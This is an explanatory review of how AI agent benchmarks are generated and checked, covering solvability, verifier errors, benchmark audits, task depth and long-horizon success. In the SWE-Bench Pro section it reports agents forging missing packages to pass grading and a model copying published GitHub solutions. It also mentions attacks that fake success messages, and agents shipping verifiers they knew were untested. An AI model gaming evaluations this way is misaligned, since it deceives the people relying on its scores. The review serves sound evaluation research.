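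One working solution proves that a task is feasible, but proving that it has no shortcut requires ruling out every easy solution. An LLM that reads a description of the scene can overlook a shortcut. Three people therefore attempted 60 sampled tasks by remote control, with two minutes per trial, and looked for shortcuts. Lin and colleagues report that the sampled tasks were solvable and "largely free of shortcuts", so a few shortcuts probably remain in the benchmark. A builder can also read solver agents' successful attempts to see whether any avoided the puzzle.

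### Making tasks impossible on purpose

Some benchmarks need impossible tasks to test whether an agent notices and stops. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) introduces FeasiGen, which makes solvable tasks impossible by removing tools. Three models first solve the original task, and FeasiGen records the tools each one used. It then removes the tools that all three used, which it treats as critical.

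Suppose the task is to cancel an order, and the successful agents used these tools:

- Agent A: find customer, get order, cancel order
- Agent B: get order, cancel order
- Agent C: get order, cancel order, send email

"Get order" and "cancel order" appear in every list, so FeasiGen removes both. But three successful solutions don't rule out a fourth. If the environment also had an "update order status" tool that could cancel an order, the task would still be possible and the label would be wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on a fixed set of tools, because an agent that can find new tools may be able to replace the missing ones.

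Two experienced annotators examined 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and judged whether any remaining tool could do the job. They confirmed that 268, or 94.7%, were impossible. At that rate, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks would still be solvable, and an agent would lose points for solving them.

FeasiGen is also biased toward easy tasks, because it keeps a task only if all three models solved it with the same critical tools. This left 1,036 of the original 2,327 tasks. It kept 107 of the 165 τ-bench tasks, which is puzzling because GPT-5.5, one of the three models, solved only 19.4% of the original τ-bench tasks in the paper's evaluation. The runs that supplied the tool lists may have allowed more attempts or used a different setup.

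Agents had to decide whether each altered task was feasible before starting it. Averaged over the four source benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of these tasks, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. An agent that always refused would score a perfect 0%, so these rates are informative only alongside success on the original tasks, which the paper also reports.

Cheng and colleagues add that agents completed hundreds of the altered tasks correctly, perhaps because the models had memorized answers from public benchmarks. Their counts don't support the claim that agents completed this many. For each agent, the number of "completed" tasks matches the number on which it failed to stop, such as 38 of the 107 τ-bench tasks for GPT-5.5. But the paper also reports how many tokens agents spent when they went ahead and failed, so some of those attempts must have failed. We therefore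 don't know how many altered tasks the agents really solved, which would have been a useful test of the labels.

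## Checking the verifier

An execution check shows that the verifier accepts at least one attempt at a task. The finished benchmark applies the same verifier to new attempts. Some will be correct in ways the builders didn't expect, and others will be wrong but look right. A solvable task can therefore still give wrong scores, because its verifier passes wrong attempts (false accepts) or fails correct ones (false rejects).

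### What verifier errors do to a score

Suppose an agent truly solves a share s of the tasks. The verifier passes a share a of its wrong attempts and fails a share r of its correct ones. The agent's score is then the correct attempts that pass plus the wrong attempts that pass:

observed score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

With a = 0.1 and r = 0.2, two agents would score as follows:

| True success rate | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Observed score |
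|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 6% | 38% |
| 60% | 48% | 4% | 52% |

A true gap of 20 points shows up as 14. Rearranging the formula explains why:

observed score = a + s(1 − a − r)

The first term is the same for both agents, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − r, here 0.7. Detecting this smaller gap with the same confidence takes about twice as many tasks. With this verifier, an agent that always fails scores 10%, and a perfect one scores 80%.

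If a and r are the same for both agents and add up to less than 1, the better agent still has the higher expected score. Errors that differ between agents can reverse the order. If the 60% agent often solves tasks in an unusual way that the verifier doesn't recognize, its false-reject rate could rise above 43%, and it would then score below the weaker agent's 38%. The weaker agent could also overtake it if more than a third of the weaker agent's failures looked enough like successes for the verifier to accept them. Much smaller differences in error rates can reverse a close ranking. For agents at 58% and 60%, the order reverses if the false-reject rate is 20% for the weaker agent and 23% for the better one.

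### Compiled verifiers and written verifiers

A rule-based generator builds the task and its verifier from the same goal conditions, as the telecom generator does with its assertion functions, so nobody has to work out from the instruction what counts as success. The most likely error is a missing condition, which causes false accepts, as with the customer who doesn't want to change plans.

An LLM that writes a verifier for a free-form task has to infer the success conditions from the instruction. For "Save a cleaned-up copy of the budget spreadsheet," it must determine whether the filename matters, whether the rows may change order, and whether the original must stay untouched. If the verifier requires a filename that the instruction never mentions, correct attempts will fail. An agent can also overwrite the original and pass if the verifier doesn't check that file. Some verifiers also check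 key steps along the way, which adds conditions to get right.

### Writing tasks first and checks second

*OpenComputer* is designed to combine free-form tasks with checks that read exact software state. Its pipeline first writes a verifier module for each of 33 desktop applications. A module contains about 18 commands that look up facts in places such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved document.

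The task generator then proposes user goals without access to these commands. The pipeline keeps a task if an existing command can check its outcome. If no command reads the necessary information but the application exposes it, the pipeline writes a new command. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each.

The builders excluded 17 tasks because a program couldn't reliably check every criterion. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for example, a program can find two boxes and an arrow in the file but may not be able to detect whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. The excluded tasks are few, but they involve layout and appearance, so the benchmark covers those less well.

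To find faults in the modules, the pipeline had an agent carry out 450 simple tasks and compared the verifier program's verdicts with those of an LLM that reviewed each run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The verifier was at fault in 76 of these, and the pipeline repaired 68. On 120 tasks that people had also graded, the repairs raised agreement with the human verdicts from about 85% to 94%.

The final verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, while an LLM judge working from screenshots matched it on 95. Small mistakes, such as typing two words into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in two, are easy to miss in a screenshot. The seven disagreements can't be put into the formula above because the paper doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects. The repair process investigates only disagreements between the program and the LLM, so it can't find an error that both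 make.

### How well models write verifiers

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error directly. An agent receives the instruction and environment that a solver would get, but no reference solution, and writes a program that passes or fails any attempt. The researchers then run the program on hidden attempts whose correct verdicts they know.

The benchmark has 4,993 hidden test cases for 222 tasks, which come from six existing agent benchmarks. Of the test cases, 1,566 are correct attempts: one reference solution per task and 1,344 valid variants, which differ in presentation or reach the goal another way. The other 3,427 are wrong, including 798 attacks designed to fool the verifier, for example by faking a success message.

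The main metric is normalized balanced accuracy. It is the percentage of correct attempts accepted plus the percentage of wrong attempts rejected, each averaged over tasks, minus 100. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. In the notation above, the metric is 100 × (1 − a − r), and verifier errors shrink the measured gap between two agents to that percentage of its true size.

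Across 19 models running in the same agent software, scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 67.4% of correct attempts and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks would score about 30%, and one that succeeds on 60% would score about 43%. This is only an illustration, since real agents' attempts may be easier or harder to judge than the constructed test cases.

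All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong attempts than at accepting correct ones. They rejected between 79% and 96% of the wrong attempts but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. The difference was largest for tasks judged by the state of the environment:

| What the verifier judges | Tasks | Correct attempts accepted, average of 19 models | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 95 | 79.2% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
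| State of the environment | 80 | 27.7% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Changes to code | 47 | 40.2% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

Most false rejects come from verifiers that reject every test case for their task. In the records of nine models, these verifiers produced between 88% and 96% of the false rejects. A benchmark builder with a reference solution can catch such a verifier by replaying the solution once and seeing it rejected. Without a reference solution, the builder might run a solver agent, see every attempt fail, and wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

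If a builder loosens a verifier just enough to accept a replay of the reference solution, the verifier may still reject other correct attempts.

### Why self-tests miss false rejects

The agents in VerifierBench could test their draft verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, but there were still many false rejects. To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 faulty verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra. Each contained a condition that the task didn't impose. In a banking task, the verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, so it rejected all nine correct attempts. In a retail task, the verifier used keywords to identify three office items, but the keywords didn't include "headphones", so it found only two items and rejected all nine correct attempts.

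Eight of the 16 verifiers had passed their self-tests. The agent's test solutions followed the same assumptions as its verifier, so they never triggered the unnecessary condition. For a bug in the Django web framework, the agent tested its verifier with a repair in `query.py`. The verifier accepted that repair but would have rejected a valid one in `__init__.py`, which the agent never tried. Testing wrong solutions doesn't expose this kind of fault either, because a wrong solution may break both a real requirement and the unnecessary one, and the verifier is then right to reject it.

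For the other eight verifiers, no correct solution had passed a complete self-test. The agents acknowledged this in their final messages but delivered the verifiers anyway. The agent in the banking example had used up its 20 allowed runs in the environment before it could finish testing. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

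Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high didn't help much. Its overall score rose 0.5 points in one agent program and fell 1.3 points in another. It also used up its allowance of runs far more often at the high setting.

Better instructions can help the agent write verifiers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives it nine short principles, one of which is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct attempts from wrong ones. On tasks from τ²-bench, removing the principles lowered agreement with official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was below the 0.56 the same agent reached with none of the system's additions, because the remaining additions led it to write more checks, and those checks rejected more correct attempts.

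False rejects remained common even with the principles. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from the full system rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. This supports the finding from VerifierBench, though the two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

### Official verifiers have defects too

Zhang and colleagues also audited the verifiers released with six existing benchmarks. Their basic method is to build attempts whose correctness is known in advance and run them through the official verifier. The verifier must accept the reference solution and a harmless variation of it, such as one with an extra lookup that changes nothing. It must reject an attempt that does nothing and a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed.

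For Agents' Last Exam, an LLM agent read the verifiers' code and reported possible defects, which counted only if a run confirmed them. For the two terminal benchmarks, the researchers damaged the reference solution's output and checked whether the verifier accepted it. Some damaged outputs still met every requirement, so the researchers judged by hand which of the accepted ones were wrong.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
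|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near miss; in another 24, doing nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a repair with one block of code missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
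| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The paper's table lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench and 70 for TB-Science, but many were never tested because the reference solution didn't work in the researchers' setup. Among the tasks they did test, the defect rates are 18% for Terminal-Bench and 8% for TB-Science. The τ²-bench figures don't cover the telecom tasks, so they aren't evidence about that benchmark's rule-based generator. The MCP-Atlas results concern a single LLM judge that grades all 500 tasks.

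Some defects are severe. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam gives full marks to a data-processing program that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another accepts a medical survival analysis in which random numbers replace the survival times. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's hand-written checks the strongest official verifiers in the audit, but a third of them accept an incomplete repair.

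Most of the confirmed defects are false accepts, whereas LLM-written verifiers mostly produce false rejects. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers tested mainly damaged solutions on the terminal benchmarks. These tests can detect a verifier that is too lenient, but not one that rejects unusual correct solutions.

Yin and colleagues also found defects in official verifiers while choosing tasks for their benchmark. They excluded 45 of 267 candidates, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

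### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 programming tasks based on real software projects, each with human-written instructions and hidden tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of these tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the original set.

In the main round of review, an LLM agent compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution. An LLM judge read failed attempts by four agent setups and decided whether the agent or the task caused the failure. Together they flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three software engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, and a final review then covered the whole set. When engineers changed an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a program using only the new instruction. The change went into the benchmark only if that program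 passed the hidden tests.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the verifier or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

Some of the 480 tasks were not badly broken. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite. Another 21, listed under "Other", had no confirmed defect. Leaving out both groups gives 236 tasks, or 32%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, cited in the paper, that about 30% of the tasks are broken, although the two counts may not cover the same tasks. The count of 236 is too low if some of the grading changes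 fixed serious errors.

One typical task with an unstated requirement involved a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program couldn't read an application's name, agents reasonably returned its folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No agent setup had solved the original version. Once the instruction mentioned removing ".app", all five systems in a later comparison solved the task.

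Some errors affected some agents more than others. The old verifier couldn't install its hidden tests if an agent had edited a sample-data file that the tests also needed to change. This caused 44 failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Because these failures depended on which files an agent edited, the false-reject rate could differ between equally capable agents, and such differences can reverse a ranking.

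False accepts can differ between agents for the same reason. The original setup graded each solution in the container where the agent had worked. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software package forged one there and passed. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's code changes into a fresh container, where these solutions fail. They also block internet access while the agent works. In an earlier round, a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. Only 237 of those successes remained once GitHub was blocked.

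On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and at least one frontier system solved every task. Each task's reference solution passes its tests, and an empty submission fails them. These results are good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but they don't show that the tests reject every wrong solution.

### What automated audits find

Most benchmark builders don't have four hundred hours of engineering time to spend. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper first step called BenchGuard, in which an LLM reads a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings together and looks for inconsistencies between them. An audit of 50 biology tasks with five models cost less than $15.

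Simply reading the files can expose serious mistakes. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction told the agent to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read a different file. Another told the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading script searched the list for ordinary drug names. An agent that followed the instruction would fail. Human reviewers had missed both errors in several rounds of review.

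The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects found during the audit. Reading the task files alone, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 exactly. When it also saw programs that agents had written for the tasks and their results, it identified 11. GPT-5.4 improved more, from 7 to 10. An agent's program can show, for example, that the grader rejects a correct answer because its rows are in a different order. These rates are probably too high, because this kind of audit had already found all 12 defects.

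BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a fairer test because experts had revised it independently. They changed 17 tasks to address 24 problems. From the task files alone, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of these exactly, and the five models together identified 20. Adding short summaries of agents' runs raised the combined total only to 21, and two models did worse. Execution evidence therefore helped most when the auditor could see a complete program.

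BenchGuard's precision, the share of its findings that are real defects, is harder to establish. On the revised BIXBench tasks, 38.7% of the findings by Claude Opus 4.6 matched an expert's correction exactly, and 67.7% matched at least partly. Tu and colleagues call this match rate "finding alignment" rather than precision because an unmatched finding may still be correct. For example, all five models flagged that one reference solution silently dropped two samples, an error the experts had missed. The measure leaves out tasks without a known defect, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a builder would get on sound tasks. The researchers reviewed the 272 unmatched findings from all five models and judged 24 to be strong possible errors, or five after removing duplicates.

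*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) describes an auditing agent with tools to explore a benchmark's files. With the same model on the same BIXBench tasks, the agent exactly identified 15 of the 24 known problems, and BenchGuard identified 13. Half of the agent's findings exactly matched a known problem. A manual check of 56 major issues, sampled from the agent's findings on 12 widely used benchmarks, confirmed 73% as described and 91% at least in part. The manual check is better evidence of precision than the BIXBench comparison, because the list of known problems is incomplete.

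Across eight benchmarks, audits of the task files alone found major problems in an average of just 53% of the tasks where audits that also included records of agents' runs found them. Reading the files is practical for every task, but it misses many problems that appear only when an agent tries the task.

Benchmark builders need to confirm that a flagged task is faulty before they delete it. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed flagged tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by almost 10%, and some models changed rank. Removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise scores, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty.

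## Whether long generated tasks are really long

A task can be solvable and correctly graded but much shorter than it looks. Suppose an agent has to change a different setting in each of twenty files, and the instruction lists all the changes. The agent can make them all with one script in a single turn. Now suppose a program has five faults, and each crash reveals only one. The agent has to fix that fault and run the program again to find the next one. This takes five turns even if the instruction quotes the first error message, although the task needs only a quarter as many changes.

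### Work and depth

Huang and colleagues describe this difference with two terms from parallel computing. A task's work is the smallest number of lines, including commands and file content, that would complete it if the agent already knew the full starting state. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs to read one output before choosing the next commands. The twenty edits have a work of about 20 and a depth of 1, while the five repairs have a work of about 5 and a depth of 5.

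The formal definition of depth is:

D* = min over π of max over e of n(π, e)

Here π is a strategy for choosing commands from what the agent has seen so far, e is a possible starting state, and n(π, e) is the number of turns the strategy needs from that state. The possible states include every state that fits the instruction, so they can differ in details it leaves open, such as a software version or the contents of a file. The definition uses the worst of these states, so a lucky guess doesn't make a task shallow. For example, a script that happens to contain the right five repairs would finish in one turn, but it would fail on a program with five other faults.

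A generator that makes later subtasks use earlier results doesn't necessarily add depth. In one of the researchers' test tasks, each of ten steps needs the previous answer, but all ten are written in a plain file, so the agent can read them and write a script that passes each answer to the next step. In a second task, each step is encrypted with the previous answer, so the agent can't read it until it has solved the step before. With a limit of three turns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed every run of the plain version, and no model passed a six-step encrypted version.

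### Estimating depth with a turn limit

Nobody can try every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth. They tell the agent that it has at most T turns, stop it after T turns, and grade the resulting state, with T set to 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The estimate is the smallest T at which either of two models passes.

Stating the limit matters because an agent without one often takes small steps that the task doesn't require. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of a short task on which an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple subtask.

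The estimate can be too high because the models may not find the most compact strategy. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash as the second model lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks on which the researchers tried it, and a third model would probably lower more estimates. Each model also gets only two attempts per limit, so two unlucky failures under a sufficient limit raise the estimate to the next limit. The estimate can also be too low, because the agent starts from only one of the possible states and a correct guess counts as a pass.

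A task gets a depth estimate only if DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves it at least once in two runs without a limit, so the tasks that are hardest for this model have no estimate.

### An audit of six datasets

Huang and colleagues applied this method to 734 terminal tasks from six datasets. Four are synthetic (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST), and two are human-curated. People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reviewed those in TerminalWorld-Verified, which come from recordings of real terminal sessions.

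| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Solved tasks that pass within 3 turns | Median depth | Median turns without a limit | Median work (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 100% | 1 | 5 | 58 |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 92% | 2 | 7 | 204 |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 98% | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 79% | 2 | 7 | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 89% | 1 | 8 | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 / 85 | 90% | 1 | 9 | 11 |

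Most of the solved terminal tasks in the audit are shallow, with 278 of the 296 synthetic tasks (94%) and 94 of the 105 human-curated ones (90%) passing within three turns. In TMax and SETA, a model can pass nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks by sending every command at once, without reading any output. The difference between synthetic and human-curated tasks is small enough to be chance, and RST, which repeatedly extends tasks that have already passed verification, has the largest share of deeper tasks of all six datasets. The audit is therefore poor evidence that LLM-written tasks are shallower than human ones.

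The synthetic tasks have a median of 68 lines, compared with 17 for the human-curated ones, so they require about four times as much work but have no more depth.

The 94% figure covers less than half of the 610 synthetic tasks in the sample. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only about a quarter of the FACET tasks and 29% of the RST tasks, and the unsolved tasks could be deeper. The researchers also left out tasks that need special hardware or large downloads. Where they had data on passes, they sampled only tasks that some model had passed or that came from a family in which a model had passed a task. Runs on the full samples, including failed runs, still averaged only 6 to 13 turns, but some failed runs may be short because the agent gave up early.

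The audit covers only terminals, where a single reply can hold a long script. In graphical software, such as the applications in *Gym-Anything*'s long tasks, an agent often has to see the screen before it can choose the next click, so the number of turns may be a better measure of a task's depth there.

### Turn counts and difficulty labels

On terminal tasks, agents usually take far more turns than the task's depth. The papers that introduced TMax and FACET report averages of 16.3 and 11.9 turns, while the median depths of their solved tasks are 1 and 2. Across all six datasets, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 6 to 10 turns on 170 tasks when it had no turn limit, and 96 of those tasks had a depth of 1.

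A task that can be done in one turn isn't necessarily trivial. Under the tightest turn limit it could meet, the model sent about as many command lines as it did without a limit. On tasks with a depth of 1, it wrote about twice as much text when limited to one turn, because it had to work out in advance what it would otherwise have looked up.

The difficulty labels in synthetic datasets are even less informative than turn counts. A label's rank correlation with pass rates is close to −1 if it tracks difficulty well and close to 0 if it carries no information. Huang and colleagues found correlations between −0.07 and −0.11 for labels set during generation, which record the difficulty requested in the prompt. The ratings that people gave their own Terminal-Bench tasks reached −0.46.

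Depth predicts difficulty to some extent. On the human-curated tasks, its correlation with other models' pass rates is −0.31 after adjusting for work. Once depth is known, the number of turns a model takes does not detectably improve the prediction. Only tasks with both high depth and high work were clearly harder than the rest.

A correlation of −0.31 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and part of the correlation might come from the method. If a model often fails a task, the task's depth estimate tends to be too high, and the task is probably hard for other models too. The researchers repeated the test on only the tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both of its runs without a limit. The correlation became stronger, at −0.43, so this bias doesn't explain it.

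### Writing each segment after doing it

Huang and colleagues try to produce deeper tasks by having an LLM agent build each one in three to six segments, inside a container with real software. The agent first explores the software and plans an overall goal. For each segment, it writes the instruction, carries out the work, and then writes the reference solution and the checks based on what happened. Each later segment starts from the state the previous one left.

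Each segment must contain a key step, where the usual approach fails in a way that only running the commands reveals. In the fourth segment of a task about a Linux plugin for private network connections, the agent has to pack the installed files into an archive that can be unpacked elsewhere. An ordinary archive unpacks without an error, but the files still refer to their old location, so the plugin won't work elsewhere until the agent corrects those paths. The instruction includes the goal and every filename the checks rely on, but doesn't mention this problem.

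The checks must fail in two situations: before the agent has done the segment, and after it has done everything except the key step. Without the second requirement, an agent could skip the step that was supposed to make the task deep. The generating agent follows these requirements as it writes, but acceptance depends only on whether the full reference solution passes in a fresh container. The researchers tested the requirements afterward by replaying the solutions with parts missing:

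| What the researchers changed | Checks that should fail | How often they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the checks before the segment's work | This segment's | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| Removed the key step | This segment's | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| Skipped the previous segment | This segment's | 462 of 501 (92.2%) |
| Removed the key step, then ran the next segment | The next segment's | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

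The next segment still passed without the previous key step in about one case in six, so the links between segments are weaker than the checks on each segment. These replays also test only whether checks accept incorrect work. All six evaluated models failed 29 of the 90 tasks that have results from every model. Some of those 29 could have checks that reject correct work, a common fault in LLM-written verifiers.

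The process yielded 105 tasks from 136 software environments, an acceptance rate of 77%. Generation cost about $1.08 per accepted task, excluding model evaluations and depth measurements. The 54 tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved had a median depth of 40 and a median work of 315 lines, and none had a depth below 10.

Delivering a task in six parts forces at least six turns, but that can't account for a depth of 40. As a further test, Huang and colleagues merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions. The model solved 16 of the merged tasks within the original limit. Eight of these kept their depth and eight became shallower, seven of them by just one level on the scale of limits. Huang and colleagues count the nine failed tasks as showing no decrease, but a failed task has no depth estimate, so the 16 solved tasks give the clearer result.

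The measured depth also includes turns spent waiting for a slow command or reading a long output, which may be of little interest.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of segments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40% | 64% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 17% | 38% |

The small gap between the top two means little, because safety refusals and empty responses removed 15 tasks from Claude's results, and refusals removed 7 from those of GPT-6.1 Sol. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Opus model, so the best available agents may score higher.

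### From one segment to six

As in the earlier example of six chained subtasks, an agent that passes each segment independently with probability p has a pᵏ chance of passing k in a row. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 0.88 of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 0.74:

- 0.88⁶ ≈ 46%
- 0.74⁶ ≈ 16%

A 14-point gap in the pass rate per segment becomes an almost threefold gap over six segments. The observed shares of runs that passed all six were 47% and 16%. The 0.88 is a geometric mean of the pass rates among runs that reached each segment, and multiplying those rates always gives the share of runs that finished, so this agreement is not evidence that segments are independent. A real prediction would need pass rates from segments that the agent attempted separately.

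Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps an agent can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 5 steps when p = 0.88, 69 steps when p = 0.99, and 693 steps when p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, a gain that barely shows on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones. These figures assume that p stays constant, steps are independent, and the agent never recovers from an error.

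Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk of failure per minute of human working time is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that data from tasks of different lengths can't show whether it does, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks produces the same falling risk curve.

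### When short tasks mispredict long ones

Multiplying the success rates of short tasks overestimates success on a long task if one step makes the next harder. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With 99% accuracy on every turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, later accuracy fell further. Earlier errors didn't have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, so it may matter less for current agents.

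A robot can also finish one subtask in a bad position for the next. In a simulated test from *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot walks through a door and then goes to an object. Based on the success rate of each skill on its own, the robot should have completed both 89% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. It sometimes came through the door facing a direction where it couldn't see the object.

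An agent can score low on a long task even if the task's parts don't interact, because independent errors accumulate. If an agent satisfies each of ten constraints 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will satisfy all ten only 35% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes from a review of agent failures that skill at subtasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task, citing agents that satisfy most constraints of a plan but fail the plan. Independent errors would produce this pattern too, so it doesn't by itself show that the parts interact.

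The product can also be too low, because an agent usually finds some tasks easier than others. Suppose it passes 98% of segments in half of the tasks and 78% in the other half. The average is 88%, which predicts a 46% pass rate for six-segment tasks. The true rate is the average of 0.98⁶ and 0.78⁶, or 56%.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction that the success rate on a chain of subtasks equals the product of the success rates on each subtask alone. They built simulated web services where an agent has to do things like renew an expired password token or repair a rejected request, with each subtask available both alone and in a chain. Across 19 models, the product matched the actual success rate for chains of two, at about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%.

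Wan and colleagues give two reasons. First, a model that can handle the early subtasks in one of these simulated worlds tends to handle the later ones too, as in the calculation above. Second, a chain's verifier checks only the final answer, the final state, and the earlier results that later steps depend on. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so these chains are shorter than one would expect from 20 subtasks.

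The 74.4% success rate leaves out two worlds, and it falls to 60.9% when they are included. These worlds contained most of the chains no model could pass. In those chains, the verifier checks intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't state. The reference solutions pass, so the tasks can be solved, but an agent may have no way of knowing which steps the verifier checks.

Even in the remaining worlds, failures were spread unevenly over the steps. In 77% of failed runs, the agent brought the services to the correct final state but then submitted a wrong or incomplete answer, and almost all of these runs came from two worlds. A longer chain gives an agent more chances to meet a step it can't do, but the risk of failure varies from step to step. Success rates on short tasks are therefore a reasonable guide to success on long ones only if the builder also runs some long tasks to see how the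 parts interact and whether the verifier requires them all.

### Long tasks made by rule

The convention of making short tasks by rule and long ones with an LLM has clear exceptions. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) generates planning puzzles such as a weekly course timetable with 35 slots. A program fills in a complete solution and then hides some of the slots. The agent has to choose from 25 candidates for each hidden slot, using tools that filter the candidates by properties such as price and check whether the rules hold.

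The number of hidden slots, from 1 to 21, controls the horizon. With no misleading candidates, or decoys, agents' step counts grow roughly in line with the number of hidden slots. The decoy budget controls difficulty separately. A decoy satisfies the rules for its own slot but breaks a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on total cost. In a test with 15 hidden slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. These separate controls give a builder finer control than adding subtasks, which changes length and difficulty together.

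The generator also guarantees that each puzzle has only one solution. It adds decoys slot by slot, and accepts a decoy only if the timetable breaks an overall rule whenever all later slots are correct, whatever mix of correct answers and decoys fills the earlier slots. This rules out any wrong timetable in which every slot satisfies its own rules. Such a timetable has a last decoy with only correct answers after it, so the generator has already checked that it breaks an overall rule.

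These puzzles are long by the usual measure, but the number of steps depends heavily on the model. On the same 324 puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 134 steps and scored 46%, while MiniMax M2.1 averaged 454 steps and scored 57%. The smallest Qwen model took 284 steps and solved almost nothing. Yang and colleagues didn't measure depth. An agent that could send many tool calls at once might need far fewer turns, because the filtering for one slot doesn't depend on the answer for another.

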